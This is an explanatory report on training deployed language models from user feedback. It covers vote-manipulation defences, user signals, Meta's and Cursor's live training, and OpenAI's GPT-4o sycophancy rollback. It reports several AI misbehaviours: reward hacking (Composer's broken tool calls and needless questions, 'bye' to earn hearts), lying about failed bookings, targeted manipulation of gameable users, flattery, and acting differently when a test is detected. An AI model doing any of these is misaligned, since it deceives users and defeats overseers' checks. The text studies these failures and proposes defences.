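Capping how many votes each account can cast also makes detection harder. Accounts with 10 votes each can't share 30 items, and about 1.4 million innocent pairs among 10,000 accounts would match on 10 shared items. The developer should therefore let people vote as often as they like, keep every vote for detection, and train on at most 10 votes from each account. Those votes should be chosen at random, because an attacker would otherwise cast the important ones first. Each topic also needs its own cap, as with paid labellers.

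Quarantine means holding votes back for a few weeks before training on them. During that time the graph fills in, and a group that looks ordinary after two shared items may be obvious after twenty. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to see which of their votes had an effect. If a group gets through anyway, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but it's much easier to delete votes before training on them.

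Reviewers can't read every vote in quarantine, so they should start with those that affect the ranking most. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far removing each vote would narrow the gap between two scores, then removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking to see whether it changes. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. A check on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop. An influential vote isn't necessarily false, but if 30 of the 40 most influential votes come from accounts opened in the same week, a reviewer should look at those accounts. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends the approach to adding and reversing votes, which is closer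 to what an attacker does.

Weighting votes by trust gives new accounts little influence at first, and more as their votes match the trusted panel's. An attacker can easily earn trust by voting honestly on answers about recipes, then use it to vote dishonestly on answers about water filters. Trust earned on one topic should therefore count for little on another, at least where someone might profit from dishonest votes.

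The developer can also reduce the weight of a suspicious group without deciding whether it is manipulating feedback. The formula for the effective number of correlated AI labellers also applies to accounts. If the errors of 25 accounts, measured against the trusted panel, have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the accounts count as 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.9), or about 1.1 accounts. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 7.4.

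Robust aggregation limits the damage even when nobody knows which accounts are false. The developer splits the accounts at random into groups, averages the votes in each group, and takes the median of those averages. Each account can affect only its own group. With 51 groups, 25 false accounts can corrupt at most 25 of them, so the median always stays within the range of the 26 clean averages. However, 51 groups need several hundred voters on the same question, and a narrow claim may have only five voters.

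### Why robust losses aren't enough

Some training losses correct for false labels. Suppose that a known share ε of labels is wrong at random. The developer can replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random errors, this equals the loss the true labels would have given. Each true label stays the same with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε. Weighting the two cases by these probabilities and adding them cancels every term that contains the opposite label.

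Coordinated labels violate the assumption that errors are random. In the earlier example of an attack on one claim, the attacker cast about 1% of all votes but 95% of the votes about lead. A correction with ε set to 0.01 has little effect there, and no correction of this form can recover the truth when most labels on a topic are false.

Limits on influence have to apply to each account, or to a whole group of accounts if there is evidence that one party runs them. Limiting the influence of each label is not enough. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss already does this, because its slope with respect to the gap between two scores never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but 200 votes from one person can still have 200 times the influence of a single vote.

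### Calculating how many forged votes a result can withstand

When a developer uses votes to decide which of two models people prefer, it can calculate how many of them would have to be false to make the conclusion unreliable. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, call this number the corruption tolerance.

Their method treats the votes as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on model A at every vote. With a bet size of 0.2, each vote for A multiplies the money by 1.1, each vote for B multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B and all the votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is good evidence that A is better.

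A forged vote can multiply the money by 1.1 at most. The tolerance is the number of times the developer can divide the final sum by 1.1 and still have $20 left:

tolerance = (ln(final sum) − ln 20) / ln 1.1, rounded down

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The gambler ends up with 1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about $3.4 million, and the tolerance is 126. Adding 200 forged votes for A could have turned a 400–400 tie into this result. The tolerance is below 200 because it also allows for luck among the genuine votes.

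The tolerance is lower still if an attacker can see honest votes and change them. Changing a vote for B to a vote for A replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the money by 1.22. Dividing by ln 1.22 in the formula gives a tolerance of 60. This figure applies to a colluding labeller who forms an honest judgement and then records the opposite.

The method guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that either A had a real advantage over B at some point or more than 126 of the votes were forged. If the models' chances of winning don't change, an advantage at some point means that A is better. A second version of the method covers the average lead so far. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks the results, and even if the attackers see every published tolerance and cast all their votes in one burst. The paper runs 14 bet sizes side by side because small bets tolerate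 more forgeries in the long run but need more votes to get started.

To test the guarantee, Khosravi and Huo replayed Chatbot Arena votes and added forged votes for a slightly weaker model. Using an ordinary confidence interval led to the conclusion that the weaker model was better in 40% of replays with 100 forged votes, and in all replays with 400. Their method led to this mistake about 1% of the time. On the real votes, the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, and the ranking of the closest of four pairs could withstand about 200. When the method had to support claims about all pairs at once, the results didn't establish whether GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

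The guarantee covers a comparison, but not a model later trained on the votes. A developer can still use it before training to calculate the tolerance for each sensitive topic, and refuse to train on topics where the tolerance is lower than the number of votes an attacker could obtain. With the bet sizes in the paper, five votes can't support any claim, even if they all agree.

### Sincere groups that look coordinated

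Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending hotels with "only a few steps" to people who use wheelchairs. Someone complains on a forum and asks other members to vote such answers down. Within two days, 300 people do so, many of them using the same suggested prompt. Their votes come in a burst, on one topic, and against the majority, so they show every sign of a coordinated attack except shared devices. The votes are coordinated, but each comes from a different person with a sincere opinion, who probably knows more about the subject than the trusted panel.

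Most of the defences above would silence people with minority preferences. A filter that discards unlikely votes removes their preferences by design. Weighting by trust penalises people who disagree with the panel, and the discount for correlated accounts would count 300 people whose votes had a correlation of 0.3 as about three. In the leaderboard example, the votes of real Hungarian speakers who like Reka Core cannot be distinguished from an attack that uses honest votes on Hungarian prompts.

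Developers should therefore reduce an account's weight when it shares an owner with other accounts, not when it only shares their opinions. Evidence of a common owner includes shared devices or payment details, votes that are always seconds apart, and agreement on unrelated subjects. The 300 wheelchair users will disagree about recipes and code as much as anyone else, but one person with 300 accounts may not bother to make their votes differ.

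If the only evidence of coordination is that people agree, the developer can check whether others share their opinion. It can recruit 30 wheelchair users who have no connection with the forum and show them the same answers without mentioning the campaign. If most of them prefer the answers that the campaign favoured, the developer can release the votes from quarantine. Recruiting people takes time and money, so this check suits large clusters better than a handful of accounts.

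The developer should also measure which groups of users get flagged. If the detector quarantines 2% of all accounts but 15% of those that write in Welsh, it has probably learned to recognise a small community. Raising the threshold for Welsh would let through more real attacks in that language, and attackers need fewer votes in a small language. Recruiting more Welsh speakers to the trusted panel avoids that trade-off, because it makes Welsh speakers' votes look less unusual and gives the developer honest labels to weigh against an attacker's.

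## Choosing which user signals to train on after deployment

A user's vote can teach a model the wrong thing even if it passes every check for manipulation. Before training a released model on user feedback, the developer has to decide how often to update the model and which user actions to treat as judgements.

In batch retraining, the developer collects feedback for weeks or months, trains a new version and releases it. Meta did this with the chatbot characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

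In near-continuous learning, the whole cycle takes hours. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with two models. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports an update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for it. Composer carries out longer coding tasks, and Cursor can release a new checkpoint of it every five hours.

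Short cycles keep the training data close to the current version's behaviour. Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, to compare training on prompts from the latest model's conversations with training on prompts from older models' conversations. With the newer prompts, the share of days on which people used the characters rose by 1.6%, and the amount of use among those who used them rose by 10.6%.

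But a five-hour cycle leaves no time to hold back suspicious votes for a few weeks, or to see whether a user regrets the advice a month later. A developer can compromise by updating quickly on signals that are hard to fake, such as code that stays in a project, and more slowly on votes.

### Explicit and implicit signals

Users give explicit signals, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, to express an opinion. Implicit signals come from things users do for their own purposes, such as keeping an edit or asking the model to try again.

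| Signal | Type | What the developer hopes it means | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Explicit | The answer helped | The user was saying goodbye, or enjoyed the flattery |
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | The answer was poor | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Another message within ten minutes | Implicit | The conversation is interesting | The last answer failed |
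| An edit kept in the code | Implicit | The edit works | Nobody has checked it yet |
| A complaint in the next message | Implicit | The answer missed the request | The user changed their mind |
| A return the next day | Implicit | The product is useful | Habit or dependence |

Complaints are the most detailed user signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and repeats that they wanted only yes or no. The complaint shows both that the answer failed and how to fix it.

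Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on the longer and more complex questions of WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the AI judges researchers use to measure improvement can miss the benefit of user feedback. They had two models rewrite answers from 1,000 real conversations, once with the user's complaint in view and once without. The larger model resolved 89% of complaints when it saw them and 70% when it didn't, and the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the rewrite based on the complaint had resolved it, and asked an AI judge to choose between the two rewrites. The judge picked the one that resolved the complaint only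 34% of the time for the larger model's rewrites and 54% for the smaller model's.

A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore discard a useful signal. However, the experiment tested rewriting rather than training, and its test of whether a rewrite addressed the complaint favoured rewrites made with access to that complaint. Another AI model decided which complaints were resolved, and its agreement with human verdicts on a sample of the real conversations was low (kappa = 0.24).

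Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. An AI filter in the same study classified only 47.9% of complaints as ones that should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question.

### Four tests for a usable signal

The rarer a signal is, the more data a developer needs to detect a change in it. Hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot. At that rate, a developer needs about 1.65 million messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. For a signal that appears on 20% of messages, detecting the same 10% relative rise takes about 6,500 messages from each version.

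A link to lasting benefit is harder to establish. Han and colleagues tested whether people who gave more feedback on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. When a person's first-day feedback ratio for hearts was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. An 8% rise in the odds would lift a 30% chance of staying to about 32%. The average message has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, so a 10-point difference mostly separates people who leave hearts from people who don't, and gives little evidence about whether better answers make people stay.

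Users can also keep returning to a model that doesn't benefit them. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use the model again, although those answers made them less inclined to act considerately towards others. To get evidence of benefit, a developer could ask a random sample of users a few weeks later whether the advice worked.

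The signal's meaning also has to be clear, and politeness often obscures it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night on attempts that a separate judge model classed as successful based on the simulated user's reaction. In an online shopping task, one version of the judge classed polite ways of giving up as approval, and performance collapsed in three of five runs. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In four of five runs, performance then stayed close for two weeks to that of training on the true outcomes, but the gains later faded because there were too few clear verdicts to learn from.

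In Kongsilp's customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Before training on a signal, developers should therefore have people check whether a few hundred of the answers that received it succeeded.

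The last test is whether the signal resists gaming. The developer should work out the easiest way for a model to raise the signal without doing better work, then look for it in existing data. At Meta, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, a sign that training on hearts would encourage the model to say goodbye. Users can game signals too, as the malicious votes in *LLM Hypnosis* showed. Code retention is harder to fake in bulk than hearts, because a user who keeps bad code in a real project harms that project.

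### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million messages and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples to learn from. This inflates the model's predictions. To convert a score to the rate in ordinary use, a developer has to divide its odds by about 111, so a score of 0.50 corresponds to a less than 1% chance of a heart.

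The team first used the scores to predict how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. For each of ten versions, it compared the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the heart rate during an A/B test. The correlation was strong, at 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

However, the researchers had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. A reward model can rank such versions well but become less reliable once models are trained to raise its scores. They next trained two versions with different weights on predicted hearts and compared them with a baseline, on at least a million live prompts each.

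| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the gain is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, even when one person sent many of them.

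Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction describes the training as maintaining them. The introduction puts the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the score gaps into preference rates, which are clearer. Labellers would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25 points) and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07 points).

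The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. So counting phrases revealed the problem at a lower weight than reading conversations did.

Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. If an answer with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart as one without, raising the share of such answers by about two percentage points raises the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain seems to have come from a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

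Some of the gain may also come from how the team measured it. The heart rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of messages, and people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. If a chat that ends in a heart shrinks from ten messages to eight, its heart rate rises from 10% to 12.5% without anyone giving another heart. Measuring hearts per user would avoid this.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for predicted hearts only when its helpfulness score is high. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score prevents a very warm answer from making up for being unhelpful, as it can when a developer adds the two scores together.

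### Using signals to rank candidates

Nie and colleagues stopped training their characters directly on user signals after trying five: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They identified four biases that a model could exploit.

| Bias | What users do | What training then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore a useful clarifying question and vote on the final answer | Long answers instead of questions |
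| Ending bias | Vote as they say goodbye | Thanks, flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios of positive to negative votes | Vote differently in, say, romantic role-play and image generation | Recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer |
| Confounding context | React to the whole conversation | High scores for any answer in a pleasant chat |

The ending bias has been linked to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT, best known from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Collecting more votes won't remove any of these biases, because sincere users produce them.

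A failed release also influenced the decision. The team used reward models to estimate how often people would prefer each new version's answers to the old version's. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations predicted 70.7%, far above the usual 50–65%, while one trained on internal testers' conversations predicted 43.7%. In the live test, the share of days with any use barely changed (+0.05%), and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%.

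Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into giving answers that the first reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two predictions as a warning, and aim for a predicted preference of about 60%, with a maximum of 65%. Those figures are based on eight releases and one clear failure, so other developers should test them before adopting them. The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of user signals on version 12. For example, emoji use jumped in both versions 11 and 12, yet version 11 was one of the most successful releases.

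The team kept two signals, the thumbs-up and the next message within ten minutes, to help rank candidate answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Labellers' preferences remain the main source of the scores.

Ranking limits the damage because it can select only answers the model already gives. If the developer picks the best of four, no answer can become more than four times as likely in the selected data, however high its score. Direct optimisation has no such cap, and in the earlier example it could change the odds between two answers almost 3,000-fold.

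The cap applies to a single round. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four answers, but repeating this over about 10,000 training steps led to the goodbyes. A developer who ranks answers by user signals should therefore limit the number of rounds between checks.

### Cursor's live training

Code gives a model developer better signals than conversation does, because an edit either stays in the project or doesn't. Cursor says its code-suggestion feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers give quick feedback on most of its suggestions by accepting or ignoring them.

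The reward can also teach the model when not to make a suggestion. If an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0, a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit to programmers was fewer interruptions.

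For Composer, the main source is Cursor's own account from March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
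| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The account gives no sample sizes, starting rates or confidence intervals. If the changes are relative, a complaint that followed 10% of tasks before would now follow about 9.7%. The model was also faster, which may partly explain why users complained less.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call. Suppose that success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. Trying scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

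In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, so penalising all of them would have been wrong. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward, though the account doesn't include details of the change.

In both hacks, the model exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Before training, a developer can list every way a task can end, including errors, questions, refusals and abandoned sessions, and check what reward the model would get for each.

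### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each hack in effect alerts developers to a problem.

Their examples give limited support to this claim. They caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they don't say that users reported either hack. Their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, but a reward hack is by definition a case where it doesn't.

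In Meta's results, user signals were misleading in one case and useful in another. Users gave 28% more hearts to a version that kept saying goodbye, a problem the company found by reading answers and counting phrases. With version 12 of the characters, live use fell even though a reward model predicted a large improvement. The team caught that failure because it was measuring live use as well as the reward model's score.

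The choice of release test is important. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source training loop for code suggestions. The loop uses acceptance as the reward, then releases a model if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. A model that raises acceptance by suggesting only trivial edits would pass this test.

Developers can also find reward hacking without users. Cursor reports unexpected hacks in the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5. Users are most likely to expose a hack that soon causes a problem they can see, such as code that doesn't run. They are much less likely to notice a security hole or a false answer they hoped was true.

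### Manipulating the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users approve of harmful answers in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models, and repeated the cycle of feedback and training until approval stopped rising. The conversations covered four settings: therapy-like chats, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

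When all the users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In the therapy-like chats, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In the booking task, where the booking tool always failed but the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave appropriate answers to the rest. This is hard to notice in average approval ratings. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% only of harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 98% approval, and one that gives each group what it approves of earns 100%. A developer would see a small improvement in satisfaction.

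Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini as an outside labeller to veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

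A veto removes only what the labeller recognises as harmful, so training can still reward subtler harmful behaviour. In the therapy-like and political settings, the veto caught much of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. Human labellers might recognise more, but they would have to read every conversation that goes into training.

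Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Models trained with the extra safety data scored as safer on these benchmarks but behaved hardly any better in the therapy-like chats. A better check is to give the model the same request from users who differ only in how independent or trusting they seem, and compare the answers.

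The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the settings to provoke the problem, used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and had no real users. They acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of people reacting this way would be enough to cause the problem.

Later evidence from real users supports that premise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, that could disempower people in ways they would regret. These conversations were rare but received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The study didn't train a model on those votes, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that training would produce targeted manipulation. Han and colleagues did train on real users' reactions, but they published only average safety results, which could miss harm to 2% of users.

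### Who is missing from the data

Even a signal with a clear meaning reflects only the people who give it. At Meta, hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose that companionship makes up 10% of messages and 0.8% of those get a heart, while only 0.02% of other messages do. The overall rate is about 0.1%, but 82% of the hearts come from companionship. A reward model trained on them would mostly learn what people want from a companion, even though the developer would also use it to score answers to other requests, such as tax questions.

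The developer can weight each type of conversation by its share of use. This corrects the balance between uses but can't recover the opinions of people who never vote. If tax answers get few heart reactions, the answers could be bad, or users could rarely send hearts in conversations about tax, even when the answers are good.

Asking a random sample of users for a rating helps only if most of them reply. If 20% reply and 90% of those are satisfied, 18% of the sample is satisfied, 2% is not, and the other 80% is unknown, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. For users who never vote, paid labellers can judge a random sample of their conversations with personal details removed. The labellers can spot wrong answers, though they can't know what those users felt.

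Problems that affect small groups of users need separate attention. Nie and colleagues found that their characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. After they collected extra comparisons and examples of the failure, the rate of English replies fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. More votes from the whole user base would not have corrected this, because few of those votes would have come from Hindi speakers.

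Each update also changes who is left to give feedback. Suppose 50 people use a chatbot in a week. Half send 10 messages each and half send 50, for an average of 30. A new version irritates 10 of the lighter users, who leave. The average among the remaining 40 is 35 messages, 17% higher than before, although nobody wrote more.

Nie and colleagues' measure of how much active users do leaves out anyone who stopped using the system. Their other measure, the share of days with any use, includes everyone in the test and would fall if people stopped, so it makes sense that they report both. But each test compared a new version with the current one for seven days, so neither group included people who had left months earlier because of a previous update.

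The model's earlier behaviour also affects the next round of training through the conversations used as prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now removes such habits from the prompts before training.

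To measure the effect of departures, a developer can keep a small random group of users on an old version for several months and count everyone who started in each group, including those who left. If more people leave the updated group while its rate of heart reactions rises, the people who disliked the change are probably leaving. The developer can then ask a random sample of those who left why they did, since their reasons won't appear in the next batch of feedback.

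## Approving, monitoring and reversing updates trained on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Users had liked the new version in a live test, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prepared such updates by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it. Several reward signals scored each answer during training, and their relative weights shaped what the model learned. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI may have trained on such votes before, since its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents them as a normal part of its training.

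| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | All users are back on an older version, and OpenAI publishes its first statement |
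| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

Before the release, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

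None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its published principles discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

Expert testers also talk to each new model before release. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The newspaper's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, the testers had doubts about the model although its numbers were good. OpenAI relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

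OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to the votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two new reward signals can together favour a flattering answer even if neither would do so alone. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main reward, but 0.6 points more on each new signal. Adding one signal leaves the flattering answer 0.4 points behind, while adding both puts it 0.2 points ahead. A developer can look for such effects by training versions of the final model that each leave out one change. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem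 came from the votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The rollback also had a flaw. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. HH was live for only about five days, so it can't explain most of a pattern that lasted for months.

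### What OpenAI promised and what it has shown since

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- let problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good
- give hands-on testing more weight, and add an optional early test for users who want to give feedback
- test for sycophancy before release, and improve its offline and A/B tests
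- check models more thoroughly against its published principles
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The sycophancy test is the best documented of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card doesn't say whether a different grader produced the test results. If the same grader was used for both, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that this grader detects.

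OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. In an addendum to the card, it then compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on new evaluation sets.

There is less evidence that a problem with a model's personality can now stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, but presents this as a safeguard against harmful cyber actions rather than against flattery.

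Small updates now get public notes, but these don't fully meet the promise about limitations. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update as making GPT-5.5 Instant's responses easier to read and better paced, and mention the loss of one feature. The entry includes no test results and lists no known weaknesses in the model's behaviour.

Long-term satisfaction is the hardest promise to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company spokesperson told them that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may be true of most people, but a count of daily users doesn't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones.

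### Recording feedback and testing the new model

A developer should start keeping records before training. For each piece of feedback, it should store a pseudonym for the account, the time, the prompt and answer, the checkpoint that wrote the answer, and every training batch that includes the feedback. Otherwise, if it discovers a dishonest account in June, it can't tell which models were trained on that account's feedback in March.

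It should then test the new model on measures that played no part in training. One source of realistic test material is the previous model's conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays them:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write one in its place.
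3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for labelling each kind, then estimate how common it will be.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The method works best when behaviour changes a lot. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The forecasts weren't strictly made in advance, because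 the researchers updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results they were trying to predict.

Replayed conversations look like ordinary use, which matters because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed ones 5.1% of the time, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time. But replays can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. They also stop after one answer, so they can't show how weeks of flattery affect a user.

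The developer should also turn each past failure into a permanent test, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It would then test every later update on the business plans and bad ideas that HH praised.

### Giving someone the power to block a release

Before any results arrive, the developer should name the people who can block a release. At least one of them shouldn't have targets for growth or usage. Anyone who overrules them should have to record why.

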